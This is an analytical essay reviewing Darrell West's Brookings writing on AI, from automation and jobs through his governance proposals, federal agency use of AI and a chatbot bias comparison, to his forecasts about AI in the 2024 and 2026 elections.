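# Darrell West's Commentary on AI Governance at Brookings

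## Darrell West, TechTank and "The Future of Work"

Darrell M. West is a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, a nonprofit research organization in Washington, D.C. He has written about technology and government for more than twenty years. Since about 2015, much of that writing has been about how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect employment, how public agencies should use it, and what rules should bind the companies that build it. These are questions of AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and working practices a society uses to control the technology. West came to the field after studying elections, political media and public administration, and he writes mostly for policymakers and general readers.

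He earned his doctorate at Indiana University in 1981 and then taught at Brown University for 26 years, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Darrell West leaving for Brookings* (2008). Brookings appointed him vice president and director of Governance Studies, one of its main research programs, from July 1, 2008. He still held the post in January 2021 but had left it by 2023. Camille Busette became interim vice president that year, according to *Camille M. Busette*, a biography from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. Brookings' current profile, *Darrell M. West*, lists him as a senior fellow in the Center for Technology Innovation.

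That center houses TechTank, the Brookings blog on technology policy. West launched it as its editor-in-chief, and in Brookings' *Announcing TechTank* he promised new data, commentary and links to the center's longer reports. He now shares the editor's title. He and Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the center, moderate the TechTank podcast, which began on August 6, 2020, according to Brookings' *Celebrating two years of tech policy with the TechTank podcast*.

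One episode from 2015 shows how a blog article differs from a Brookings report. West's assistant exchanged emails with "Amy", who was arranging a meeting for someone else, and only later noticed that Amy was a computer program. In April, West and his assistant wrote a TechTank post about it. *What happens if robots take the jobs?* (West, 2015), a 22-page report with 72 endnotes published that October, opens with the same story, then surveys the evidence on automation and proposes several reforms. Brookings then advertised the report in another short post, *How robots, artificial intelligence, and machine learning will affect employment*.

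West speaks only for himself in either format. Brookings' *Research independence and integrity policies* state that the conclusions in all published work are solely the authors' own, that the institution takes no positions, and that donors may not try to influence recommendations. The notice under West's *Will robots and AI take your job?*, a post tied to his 2018 book, mentions "a diverse array of funders" without naming any.

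"Guardrails" is West's general word for rules and safeguards that limit harm from AI while allowing its use. For example, a rule might let police search for a suspect with facial recognition software but forbid them to arrest anyone on the software's match alone. "Agency capacity" means the staff, expertise, budget and procedures a government body needs to use or oversee AI competently. A benefits office lacks it if it buys a fraud-detection program but employs nobody who can check the program's errors. "Transparency" means disclosing that an AI system is in use, what data it was trained on, and how it reaches its results. A bank, for instance, could tell loan applicants that software had scored them, and on what grounds. West came to AI through the labor market, so his first book on the subject has a different vocabulary and is mostly about wages, health insurance and pensions.

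### What robots do to jobs

Brookings' *The Future of Work* (2018) is the transcript of a May 14, 2018 event at which West presented *The Future of Work: Robots, AI, and Automation*. He began his argument by comparing AT&T, which was worth about $20 billion and employed 564,000 people in 1962, with Apple, which was worth $800 billion and employed 116,000 in 2017. Apple was worth forty times as much and had about a fifth of the staff. West attributed the difference to software, which lets a company grow without hiring in proportion, and to new business models that replace permanent staff with outsourcing, temporary workers and jobs without benefits.

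Apple's small payroll is poor evidence that machines have replaced people, since a company that outsources its manufacturing has moved those jobs to other companies' payrolls. It is much better evidence that business models have changed. West said at the launch that he wanted people to look at automation and business models together.

He was less consistent about whether there will be too few jobs or jobs that don't match workers' skills. In 2015 West wrote that "we will not need all the workers that we have", although he also reported the doubts of economists such as David Autor, who saw little evidence that computers explained the recent slowdown in job creation. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence will disrupt the future of work. Are we ready?* summarizes the book as saying that the new jobs are mostly better but fewer. Yet when an audience member at the launch asked about employers' duties,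 West answered that new jobs would certainly come and that the problem was a mismatch between the skills they need and the skills workers have. Retraining addresses a mismatch but helps much less if there are too few jobs, and West proposes remedies for both problems without saying which he thinks is more likely.

For the scale of the disruption he relied on five forecasts: from Bruegel, a European think tank; from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford University; two from the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm; and from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. All of them predate today's large language models. West set them out in his post with these sources and dates:

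| Forecast | Date in West's notes | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruegel | July 2014 | EU jobs at risk of computerization | 54% |
| Frey and Osborne | September 2013 | US workers with a high probability of seeing their jobs automated within 20 years | 47% |
| McKinsey, first study | January 2016 (press report) | Paid activities that existing technology could automate | 45% |
| McKinsey, second study | December 2017 | Work activities open to automation by 2030 | 30% |
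| OECD | 2016 | Highly automatable jobs in 32 countries | 14% |

West then took "the 38 percent mean of these forecasts" as a possible employment impact. At that level, he wrote, Western democracies could turn authoritarian and the United States would look like Syria or Iraq. Thirty-eight is the average of the five numbers, but they measure different things. Two count activities, and a job can survive losing a third of its activities. The other three count jobs that machines might be able to do, which is not the number employers will cut, let alone the number of people who will end up without work.

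West made a similar slip in the launch talk. He added the OECD's 14 percent to the 33 percent unemployment rate he gave for young Black men and got roughly 50 percent, which he called a catastrophe. That total is right only if every automatable job disappears and nobody who loses one finds another.

He had a better argument available, and he made it in the same post. Unemployment of 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis was enough, in his view, to produce the Tea Party movement and help elect Donald Trump. If small increases in joblessness have large political effects, the case for preparing doesn't need a forecast anywhere near 38 percent. (It does need West's reading of those elections, which is itself open to dispute.)

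The book's summary also repeats estimates that AI would write a high school essay by 2026, drive a truck by 2027 and perform surgery by 2053. But chatbots were writing school essays by the end of 2022. At the launch, West cited the economist Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, as predicting that a third of American men aged 25 to 54 would be out of work by 2050. The 2015 report had given Summers's figure as a quarter of middle-aged men a generation later.

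### Why irregular work breaks the benefits system

The next step in the argument, which concerns benefits, holds even if automation destroys few jobs overall. West explained in 2015 that since the Second World War, the United States has delivered most social benefits through employers, with public programs for the poor and the elderly. Employees had to work about 60 percent of full time, or 24 hours a week, to qualify for full benefits. Social Security, the federal pension, also depends on a record of paid work.

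This arrangement suited an economy in which most people who wanted a steady job could find one, but it fails people who split their hours among several employers. Someone who works 15 hours a week at each of three jobs works 45 hours in total but falls short of the threshold at all three. At the launch, West said he knew many young people in roughly this position, with two or three part-time jobs and no health or retirement benefits from any of them.

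His central proposal is therefore to separate benefits from jobs. In 2015 he borrowed the European term "flexicurity" for a system that offers health care, education and housing assistance to everyone, whether or not they have a job. At the launch he spoke of reinventing the social contract, and the book's summary lists "citizen accounts with portable benefits" among its recommendations. Portable benefits belong to the person and move with them.

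West's most detailed proposal was for education. Under his 2015 plan, the employer, the worker and the government would all pay into an account for each worker, modeled on a retirement account. The money could grow tax-free in cash, stocks or bonds, and the worker would draw on it for courses and retraining throughout life. West took the idea partly from France's "individual activity accounts". In the 2018 talk, he called his proposed accounts "citizen learning accounts" and argued that America invests in people's education until about age 25 and then leaves them on their own.

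He also wanted to widen the definition of work to include parenting, volunteering and mentoring, so that people who do these things could earn benefits too. His model was Britain. In 2015 he described volunteering there as something that can count as looking for work and so help a person qualify for national insurance credits. At the launch he said more broadly that Britons can qualify for social benefits by volunteering. The scheme he described in 2015 is narrower, for people who are already claiming benefits, and is weaker support for granting pension rights to parents and mentors.

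The 2018 list also included paid family leave, a 30-hour week to spread the available work over more people, and the earned income tax credit, a payment to low earners through the tax system. In 2015 West had wanted the credit paid monthly and extended to people higher up the income scale.

West's position on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, is unclear. Brookings' summary lists it as a recommendation, but in the 2015 report West put it under things to consider. At the launch he attributed the idea to "some people" and described two versions without choosing between them. In the liberal version, recipients get $2,000 a month and keep most existing benefits, while in the conservative one the $2,000 replaces them.

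### One worker's case

A delivery driver whose company reclassifies her from employee to independent contractor may lose benefits even though she drives the same route. In *The Future of Work*, a 2021 Legal Talk Network interview, West said that people without a permanent job tend to lose health insurance, disability insurance and the employer's contribution to a retirement account. His host Alan Pierce, a lawyer for injured workers, added that unemployment insurance and workers' compensation are also at stake.

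West's proposals would restore some of this. He wanted universal health coverage that she could buy without an employer, and he thought the Affordable Care Act of 2010 had shown that this could work. According to the book's summary, the government would provide retirement contributions for people in nontraditional work, including her. Her learning account would move with her, but it would grow more slowly because companies in the 2015 design pay in only for their current employees. The proposals are weakest on disability insurance. West told Pierce that "we need to figure out how to provide" it but said no more about it.

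The alternative is to stop the company from reclassifying her, which would bring back the whole package at once. West favored tougher rules here too, and California had tried them with a law that made it harder to treat such workers as contractors. Uber, Lyft and other companies then spent some $200 million on Proposition 22, a ballot measure that exempted them, and about 58 percent of voters approved it in November 2020. West admitted he didn't know whether the money or a real dislike of the rules had decided the vote. He proposed a public education campaign, which is a weak response to such a large defeat.

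### What the book asks of government

Because these programs need legislative majorities to pass, West extended his plan to the political system. He compared the present to the years from the 1890s to the 1930s, when the United States moved from farming to industry and adopted the income tax, women's suffrage, the direct election of senators, unemployment insurance and Social Security. He argued that a transition to a digital economy calls for reform on the same scale. Without it, he expected "Trumpism on steroids", meaning a populism driven by economic anxiety that outlasts Trump.

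Two of West's reforms concern voting. He would abolish the Electoral College, the state-by-state system that lets a candidate win the presidency with fewer votes than an opponent. His case rests on geography, since 15 percent of US counties produce about 64 percent of economic output, and he feared that the prosperous areas might soon have 30 senators and the rest 70. Abolishing the Electoral College would address only part of that problem, because it would leave the Senate unchanged. He was also drawn to Australia's rule that everybody must vote or pay a small fine, because parties facing a full electorate have less reason to appeal only to their base.

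West also left open the question of who would pay. At the launch he said it "looms large", and he closed by asking whether Americans would give up 20, 30 or 40 percent of their income to support one another. He said he couldn't predict the answer.

Very little in this program concerns AI systems themselves. Neither the launch talk nor Brookings' summary proposes testing AI systems before release, auditing them, requiring their owners to disclose anything or holding developers liable for harm. The only regulation West singled out in the talk was occupational licensing, which he wanted to reduce so that a laid-off factory worker could more easily become an electrician or a plumber. In his account, government should help people adapt to a technology that arrives more or less as its makers design it.

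His testimony to Congress from the same spring has the same slant and even less about workers. *How the Innovation Economy Leads to Growth* (West, 2018), presented to the Joint Economic Committee on April 25, 2018, recommends six steps: more federal research spending, more support for AI and data analytics, a national data strategy, education in science and engineering, better infrastructure and wider internet access. It omits portable benefits and a broader definition of work, the book's most distinctive ideas, so it can't confirm them.

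His concern about AI in his testimony to the committee was that the country would fall behind. The federal government was investing only $1.1 billion in unclassified AI technology, he said, citing Greg Brockman of OpenAI, while China had set a goal of $150 billion. His proposal closest to a rule for AI was a data strategy. He complained that the country had no uniform standards for data access, sharing or protection, but the harm he identified was that researchers and developers couldn't get enough data. The only step he called a "regulatory action" was for states and cities to approve small cell towers faster.

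## Policy proposals written with John Allen, 2018 to early 2021

The day before West testified, Brookings published a broader report that did propose rules for AI. In *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world*, West and Allen (2018) surveyed uses of AI from stock trading to policing and made nine recommendations. John R. Allen, a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan, became president of Brookings, and therefore West's boss, in November 2017.

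Three of the nine recommendations would help the industry grow by giving researchers better access to data, increasing government spending on AI research, and teaching more digital skills in schools. Two others call for a federal advisory committee and cooperation with states and cities on their AI policies. The remaining four set limits. West and Allen wanted governments to regulate broad principles rather than specific algorithms, take complaints of bias seriously, preserve human control, and punish malicious uses.

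Some of the recommendations have little substance. The one on human control consists almost entirely of other people's ideas, such as the computer scientist Oren Etzioni's rule that an AI system should disclose that it isn't human, and West and Allen didn't say which of these ideas they would write into law.

### Broad principles and the case against Europe

Regulating broad principles means the law sets a required result and lets companies choose how to achieve it. For example, a legislature could forbid lenders to discriminate by race but let each lender choose its own software. West and Allen preferred this to governments "trying to crack open the 'black boxes'", meaning systems whose workings outsiders can't see. They argued that regulating individual algorithms would limit innovation.

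West and Allen used Europe as a cautionary example. The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), was about to take effect in May 2018. They thought that a strict reading of it, together with older limits on collecting street-level data, would hinder the detailed mapping that self-driving cars need. They concluded that the EU was putting its own manufacturers and software designers at a significant disadvantage. They favored the lighter American approach, although they complained that the United States had no national data strategy.

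Their account of the GDPR is inconsistent, though. Their case against Europe relies on a description, quoted in the recommendation, in which the law prohibits any automated decision that "significantly affects" EU citizens. In an earlier chapter of the same report, they describe a much milder law, under which people can contest such decisions and ask for a human to intervene.

The principle also has a gap. A regulator can compare a bank's approval rates for Black and white applicants without examining its software, but explaining a suspicious difference usually requires somebody to examine it. West and Allen partly conceded this when they wrote that "more transparency is needed in how AI systems operate". They also described a dispute over a New York City Council bill that originally required companies to open their source code to public inspection. Its sponsor dropped that requirement and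 settled for a task force, partly for fear that vendors would refuse to work with the city. West and Allen reported the criticism of this decision but didn't take a side.

Amazon paid for the report. Allen sat on the board of one company in fields the report covers and advised another. A note at the end discloses these ties. They don't show that anyone shaped the argument, but Amazon's funding is relevant because the report advises governments not to inspect algorithms.

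The proposal for an advisory committee came from a bill already before Congress, the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017. The bill would have had the secretary of commerce set up a committee to study jobs, bias, privacy and competitiveness, among other things, and report within 540 days. West and Allen endorsed the bill but wanted the report in 180 days because the field was moving so fast. A similar federal body, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, began work in May 2022 and sent the president its first-year report the following May (NAIAC 2023). The report took about twice as long as West and Allen wanted and came five years after they asked for one.

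### "Turning Point" and the public mood

*Turning Point* (West and Allen, 2020), published on July 28, expanded the report's short list into a full governance plan. It has chapters on health care, education, transportation, e-commerce and national defense, and argues that near-term policy decisions will determine whether AI does more good or harm.

Part of the case for acting is a "techlash", or public hostility to technology companies and their products. West and Allen support it with surveys by Brookings, which Hemphill summarized in a 2021 review published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank:

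| Question | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| View of AI (2018) | 14% very positive, 27% somewhat positive | 23% not very positive | 36% |
| Comfort with robots | 16% comfortable | 61% uncomfortable | 23% |
| Willingness to ride in a self-driving car (adult internet users) | 23% would | 61% would not | 16% (the remainder) |
| Does facial recognition violate personal privacy? | 28% no | 42% yes | 30% |

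These numbers show unease about robots and driverless cars, but not a backlash against AI in general. More respondents were positive about AI (41 percent) than not (23 percent), and more than a third gave no opinion. The questions were also about technologies, while a techlash is at least partly about companies, and a single round of answers can't show whether hostility is growing. West had better evidence from governments. California had passed a privacy law, and several cities had banned police use of facial recognition.

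### A hospital tool under the plan

Suppose a hospital buys software that scores patients on their risk of serious illness, and has a nurse call those with high scores. The developers trained the software on past medical spending as a stand-in for illness. Patients who couldn't get to a doctor spent little, so they get low scores however sick they are.

The developer would have the first chance to catch this. West had set out the company's duties in *The Role of Corporations in Addressing AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, a September 2018 paper for Brookings, and the book kept them. The company would publish a code of ethics and hire ethicists who report to its board every year. An internal review board, representing a cross-section of the company's stakeholders, would examine the product before release. In this case, an ethicist might ask early on whether spending is a fair measure of sickness. These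 measures address the problem that programmers make value choices all day and nobody has the job of noticing them.

Developers would also annotate their code to explain important decisions as they make them, and the company would keep the annotations as an audit trail. West told the interviewer Andy Fitch that software with millions of lines quickly becomes impossible to understand, even for professionals. With annotations, an outsider could find the note "we used spending" and see what went wrong. That works because a person made the bad choice. Annotations would help much less if the software had picked up the bias from patterns in its data, since there would be no decision to explain. Still, asking companies to document the inner workings of their algorithms was a real change from April 2018, when West and Allen had warned governments to stay away from them.

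The next proposal is a third-party audit, in which an independent firm tests whether the scores treat groups differently. An auditor who compared equally sick patients with different incomes would find the error quickly. But when West answered questions about the book on Reddit, he said organizations "should consider" audits, so the hospital's supplier could decline one. West also suggested trying health tools in local pilot projects first.

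The AI impact assessment is the most formal of the proposals. It is modeled on the environmental impact statement, which the United States adopted around 1970 to make builders study a project's effects in advance. The organization deploying an AI system would write down the system's likely social and ethical consequences and how it might reduce the harm. At the book's launch, which Brookings covered in *Why the World Is at a Turning Point with Artificial Intelligence* (2020), West limited the idea to publicly financed AI that affects large numbers of people, "like millions". It's unclear whether the hospital tool qualifies. One hospital doesn't treat millions of patients, although a supplier with customers nationwide might reach that many, and West didn't say whether public insurance payments to a hospital make its software publicly financed.

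Legislators would write two kinds of rules for the tool. Horizontal rules apply across all industries, and vertical rules cover one sector, such as health care. West told Fitch that the choice should depend on how widely a problem spreads across industries. Privacy needs a horizontal law because a weakness in one industry exposes the others, while a standard for the accuracy of medical scores would be vertical. Health care already has fairly strong privacy rules, so a horizontal law would matter more once a patient's data reached, say, a company that sells fitness trackers.

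West wanted agencies to address biased scores by enforcing the discrimination laws that already apply to physical businesses. The book adds that Congress should define when companies are culpable for harm, and that insurance should cover some of the risk. Developers would also have to offer injured patients some remedy.

The plan would also give each relevant federal agency, such as the health department, an advisory board of outside stakeholders. In 2018, West and Allen endorsed a single committee. The newer design resembles one in Techdirt's *Washington's Growing AI Anxiety*, which argued that separate committees would duplicate some work but study each subject in more depth. Finally, the plan would revive the Office of Technology Assessment to advise Congress on whether tools like this one need a new law.

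The spending error would therefore face many checks, but the early ones depend on the developer's goodwill and the later ones depend on agencies that may not have enough staff. In Brookings' April 2021 talk *Policymaking and Artificial Intelligence*, the moderator asked whether the government was ready to regulate AI. West's short answer was no. He said good AI specialists could earn $1 million a year in industry and agencies couldn't compete.

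### Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment gave members of Congress nonpartisan research on science and technology until 1995, when the new Republican majority under Newt Gingrich closed it. West called this "stunningly poor judgment", since the internet was just taking off. He made the full case for reviving the office in the Brookings paper *It is time to restore the US Office of Technology Assessment*. The new office would employ ethicists, sociologists and lawyers to study job losses, bias, safety and inequality. It would recommend policies to Congress but have no regulatory power.

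West noted that the old office had 140 full-time employees and a budget of over $20 million when it closed, and he wanted the new one to match the size of the industry it studied. The old budget was small by federal standards. A new office would also be easy to set up because the law that created the old one was never repealed. Congress would only have to fund it again, according to the Washington Examiner's *Restoring Congress's Brain*.

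West was less convincing on why Congress needs it. He argued that the existing bodies fall short because the Congressional Budget Office and the Congressional Research Service have too many other duties, and the White House science office works for the president. He left out the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. It began assessing technologies on a trial basis in 2002 and made this work permanent in 2008, according to the R Street Institute's *Time to Reeducate Congress About Science and Technology*. It hoped to expand the group to as many as 140 staff, the size of the office Gingrich closed. So West's claim that legislators had lacked "an organized entity" for 25 years is too strong, and he needed to explain what a separate office would do better.

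Speed is another difficulty. A former staff member who directed the old office's last report wrote in Governing that its studies were generally slow, and that any revival should change how it chooses and manages them. West had thought 540 days was far too long for an advisory committee, but he set no deadlines for a revived office.

### National rules for cars, treaties for weapons

West used self-driving cars to show why uniform national rules are needed. The federal government regulates how manufacturers design safe cars, while states and localities license drivers and set speed limits. In a self-driving car the driver is part of the design, so this division stops making sense. West told Fitch that manufacturers can't build one model for Montana and another for Illinois. Delay would also mean avoidable deaths, as the book cites an estimate that full deployment would save 11,000 American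 lives a year.

The Montana example is weaker than it sounds, because software can obey one speed limit in Montana and another in Illinois. West and Allen had themselves written in 2018 that software is the key to these vehicles, "not the physical car or truck itself". Conflicting state rules on equipment or backup drivers would be a more serious obstacle. The death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in March 2018 was a better argument for national rules. Arizona had recruited the company and given it wide latitude on road testing, so a national minimum standard might have protected people there as well as helping manufacturers.

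He didn't extend the argument to all of AI or ask for general preemption, in which federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In the same interview, he described state privacy laws and city limits on facial recognition as the start of a new social contract.

In March 2021, West and Allen's *It is time to negotiate global treaties on artificial intelligence* proposed six principles for such treaties, most of them about war. Countries would build human rights and the protection of civilians into military AI, and leave final decisions on missile launches and drone attacks to people. They would keep AI out of the systems that command nuclear weapons. They would promise not to launch unprovoked attacks on one another's power grids, hospitals or financial networks. They would also share information about how they test AI weapons and accept inspections.

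West and Allen took the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as their model, and argued that a deal would be easier before armies had built AI into their plans. They insisted that China and Russia take part, since otherwise the democracies would bind only themselves. In an August 2018 Brookings survey, only 30 percent of Americans wanted their country to develop AI for warfare, but 45 percent did when told that adversaries were already doing so.

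Verification is the hard part, and the article covers it in one line about expert meetings, information exchange and periodic site visits. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a human's permission and one that doesn't may be the same machine running different software, which its owner can change after the inspectors leave. West's treaty is open to the same doubt he raised a month later about European plans to make companies prove that their AI is safe, when he asked, "What does that mean in practice?"

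In the treaty article, West and Allen warn that AI in nuclear command could pose "an existential threat to humanity". West otherwise dismissed such fears in these years. He told Reddit users that he worried about bias, opacity and safety, not about robots enslaving people, and he called Elon Musk's warnings "overblown".

### The reviewers' objections

Hemphill praised the recommendations as thoughtful but complained that West and Allen don't discuss the technology industry's economic power and political influence. This is a little unfair, because by Hemphill's own summary, they ask agencies to enforce the law against anticompetitive practices and propose reconsidering the legal immunity of digital platforms. In his 2018 ethics paper, West had called technology companies "digital sovereigns" that set their own rules, but he lacked a remedy on the same scale. When Fitch raised the market dominance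 of a few companies, West said the country needed "a national conversation" and significant regulatory reform, but didn't say what the reform should be.

Hemphill also doubted that company ethicists would have any authority beyond giving advice, or that Americans would trust these companies to appoint the right people. West's best answer, in the 2018 paper, was that ethicists would report to the corporate board, codes would be public, and legislation might have to impose safeguards if these measures proved inadequate. This would make companies' ethics work more visible, but Hemphill is right about the lack of authority. West wrote that companies should "consult" their review boards, which leaves them free to ship a product over a board's objections. He also gave no test for deciding when voluntary measures had failed.

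In a 2023 review, Robles and Mallinson called the book excellent in its scope but found its regulatory recommendations limited in depth. One of their complaints was that it says little about criminal justice. West covered this better elsewhere. In a 2018 paper, he proposed minimum accuracy standards for facial recognition in policing and certification of each system's accuracy rates, and at the launch he warned that crime predictions based on biased records would also be biased.

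Their larger objection was that West and Allen urge a balance between innovation and regulation without showing how to strike it. West had two answers. At the launch, he partly denied that the two conflict, arguing that clearer guardrails would make innovation easier. When the moderator asked him in April 2021 to explain the book's idea of "distributed collaboration", he said that experts from government and industry should write technical standards together, as they had for mobile phones. His model was the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that develops such standards. But while phone companies all gained from phones that could call one another, a company with a biased hospital tool may gain nothing from a strict standard. Engineers also can't decide for everybody how much bias is too much.

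West gave a better answer later in the same talk, drawing on the EU's new proposal to regulate AI according to risk. The proposal placed the heaviest duties on systems that could injure people or lead to their arrest. This at least gives regulators a way to decide where to be strict and where to leave companies alone. West called it "a good way to think about it" and noted that the proposal's risk assessments resembled the book's impact statements. Three years earlier he had presented European rules as a handicap to European companies. He still wouldn't endorse adopting all of the EU's rules in the United States, saying "we have to kind of wait and see".

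## Federal agencies, generative AI and a possible regulator, late 2021 to 2024

West said in April 2021 that the government wasn't ready to regulate AI. Over the next two years he took up a more basic question, whether federal agencies could use AI competently themselves. His own list, *Brookings Reports by Darrell M. West*, includes three papers on it, published in November 2021, March 2022 and April 2023.

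Brookings' 2021 paper *How robotic process and intelligent automation are altering government performance* covers two kinds of software. Robotic process automation follows if/then rules, such as paying an invoice when it meets certain conditions. Intelligent automation adds machine learning, so a program can also sort complaints or identify the topics of a hearing from its text.

West compiled his figures from agencies, consultants and companies that sell automation, and gathered no data of his own. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, credited a program called Truman with reviewing over 4,000 vendor offers and saving over 5,000 staff hours. At the Social Security Administration, automation cut the time employees spent on each of 20,000 returned payments a year from three minutes to three seconds, saving about 1,000 hours a year, or about half of one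 employee's working time. West gave no costs to set against the savings.

More than two dozen federal departments used rule-following software. Far fewer used machine learning, and West said this was because most public agencies didn't have staff who could run it.

### Six steps for agencies

In Brookings' *Six Steps to Responsible AI in the Federal Government*, West tried to turn principles such as fairness and transparency into office routine. He wanted agencies to do six things:

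1. Write concrete codes of conduct. Some rules, such as protecting privacy, would bind every agency. Others would depend on the agency's mission, so the military would need rules on keeping people in control of weapons.
2. Give employees tools with safeguards built in. Templates now let officials who can't program set up AI applications, so West wanted ethicists, social scientists and lawyers to help design the templates.
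3. Set benchmarks. An agency would check whether a system's results are fair, whether it reaches them by a fair process, and where it makes systematic errors.
4. Adopt technical standards. Experts would agree on common solutions, for example to stop a lending program from using a stand-in for race when the law forbids it to use race itself.
5. Start with pilot projects and "sandboxes", which are closed trial settings, so that a mistake reaches few people.
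6. Build a workforce that mixes technical staff with lawyers, ethicists and policy experts.

The benchmarks and standards face a problem that West raised at the start of the paper, where he quoted the criminologist Richard Berk and colleagues, who found that a system can't satisfy all kinds of fairness at once. Suppose a program flags benefit claims for fraud in two groups of 100 people, with 50 fraudulent claims in one group and 20 in the other. It catches 80 percent of the fraud in both groups, and 80 percent of the people it flags in each are guilty. By those measures it treats the groups alike. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 honest people in the first group and 4 of the 80 in the second, so an honest claimant in the first group is four times as likely to face an investigation. West didn't say who should decide which kind of equality matters.

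West was also undecided about human oversight. He wanted people to stay involved in some decisions, but cited Ben Green of the University of Michigan, who doubts that people oversee algorithms well.

An agency's capacity to use software for sorting claims depends on hiring, buying and testing. On hiring, West mostly proposed training existing staff through college courses, certificates and online classes. That would help officials ask better questions, but it doesn't solve the problem he had raised in 2021, that industry pays AI specialists far more than agencies can. On buying, he advised commercial products for ordinary tasks and custom software for unusual ones. Microsoft, which sells software to the government, funded the Brookings program behind the 2021 and 2022 papers, and both papers include a disclosure of this funding. His best material on testing came from a GSA security guide,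 under which every bot gets a trial run, a named owner, an activity log and an annual review.

West returned to federal purchasing in Brookings' *Reforming federal procurement and acquisitions policies*. The government spends about $665 billion a year on outside goods and services, and he proposed eight reforms to the process. Three would spread contracts more fairly among regions and firms, and two others involve AI. One would teach purchasing officers enough about software to judge bids for it, and the other would use machine learning to flag odd invoices or bids for a person to examine.

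West's evidence that agencies had lost expertise is weak. He pointed to a 15 percent rise in annual federal retirements between 2015 and 2022, but the 2021 figure was below the 2015 one, and retirements mean little without hiring figures. He also put contract and grant workers at 3.3 million, while his own table gives 4.1 million and 1.2 million, a total of 5.3 million. Still, his basic point doesn't depend on these numbers, because an official who can't evaluate a program has to trust the company selling it.

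### Four questions for two chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and within two months it had more than 100 million monthly users, according to Brookings' *The politics of AI*. West, who had been writing about software that agencies buy, then turned to software that anyone could use and how it might affect public opinion.

In March 2023 West compared ChatGPT with Google's new rival, Bard, in Brookings' *Comparing Google Bard with OpenAI's ChatGPT on political bias, facts, and morality*. He asked each chatbot four questions and printed the full replies. Bard gave three versions of each answer, and he used only the first.

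| Question | Bard | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Should Russia have invaded Ukraine? | No, the invasion was illegal and a mistake | No opinion; conflicts call for peaceful solutions |
| Should Congress ban TikTok? | Up to Congress; a ban would hurt creators and advertisers | No opinion; history of Trump's attempted ban in 2020 |
| Assessment of Donald Trump | "Complex and polarizing"; no mention of his impeachments | No opinion; his policies, both impeachments and January 6 |
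| Assessment of Joe Biden | First year "a mixed bag"; several mentions of low approval ratings | No opinion; his career, orders and proposals |

West concluded that designers choose which facts a chatbot includes, and that these choices could affect how people vote and argue. He also thought that neutrality can mislead, writing that ChatGPT's refusal to judge Russia's invasion of Ukraine "takes Russia off the hook".

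This is a fair reading of the replies, but it can't establish that either product had a political leaning. Chatbots often give different answers to the same question. Comparing Bard's three answers would have been the easiest way for West to check for this, but he set two of them aside. The Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* describes a more reliable approach that combines four methods, partly because political quizzes force a chatbot to pick from set responses. West's open questions avoided that problem, but he needed to ask many more of them and repeat each one.

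He also wrote that both tools "mainly stuck to the facts". Yet Bard's reply described Trump as having served as president "since 2017", as if he hadn't left office two years earlier. (Google is a Brookings donor, which the post discloses.)

### The 2024 election forecast

In the spring of 2023, the Republican National Committee answered Biden's reelection announcement with an AI-generated video of a dystopian second term. In *How AI will transform the 2024 elections*, which Brookings published that May, West treated the video as a sign of what was coming. He predicted that campaigns might soon respond to events in minutes, and that they would use commercial data to find the few undecided voters and tailor messages to them. He also expected that people without technical skills would make sophisticated fakes, that few would disclose their use of AI because no rule required it, and that voters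 would find it "impossible" to tell real appeals from fake ones. He was more cautious about the effect on the result, but noted that a few tens of thousands of votes might decide the race.

Later studies found much less deception than this suggests. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. Half involved no intent to deceive. For the other 39, they estimated that somebody could have made similar material without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. A human impersonator could also have recorded the fake robocall in Biden's voice that urged people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the AI version took its maker 20 minutes and $1.

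Kapoor and Narayanan argue that false material has always been harder to distribute than to make, and that it mostly convinces people who already want to believe it. If they are right, West put too much weight on how easy the tools had become to use.

Their 78 cases aren't a full count, though. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, agreed that the worst predictions had not come true but thought it just as rash to dismiss the threat. After months of searching they had found only 71 examples, partly because platforms don't let researchers filter political ads by AI use. AI material in general was fairly common. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, classed about 12 percent of images and 1.4 percent of texts in election posts from July to September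 2024 as AI-generated. A tenth of the accounts that shared AI images shared 80 percent of them.

West's prediction about disclosure held up best. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) collected websites, emails and X posts from 12,977 American candidates between 2023 and 2025. Their software detected AI in 7.5 percent of text samples from campaign websites, but they found a disclosure of AI use on only one site. They checked 505 X posts with apparently AI-made images and found no disclosures.

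The image result is weaker than it looks because many of the flagged images may not be AI-generated. In a trial on 340 images, half of them AI-generated, the detector wrongly flagged about a tenth of the ordinary ones, and it flagged only 6.1 percent of campaign images. Some of the 505 posts may therefore have had nothing to disclose. The text result is enough to support West. By 2025, 26 states had laws on deceptive AI in elections, but candidates covered by them used no less AI overall. Most of those laws apply only to "materially deceptive" content, so a candidate could usually leave AI use undisclosed without breaking them.

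West's forecast fits the 2026 midterms better than the election he wrote it for. Sponsors had spent more than $137 million on AI-generated ads by mid-October, Walker reported in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads* (2026). The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted more than 220 such ads, most of which didn't disclose the use of AI, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). Neither number shows that the ads changed votes.

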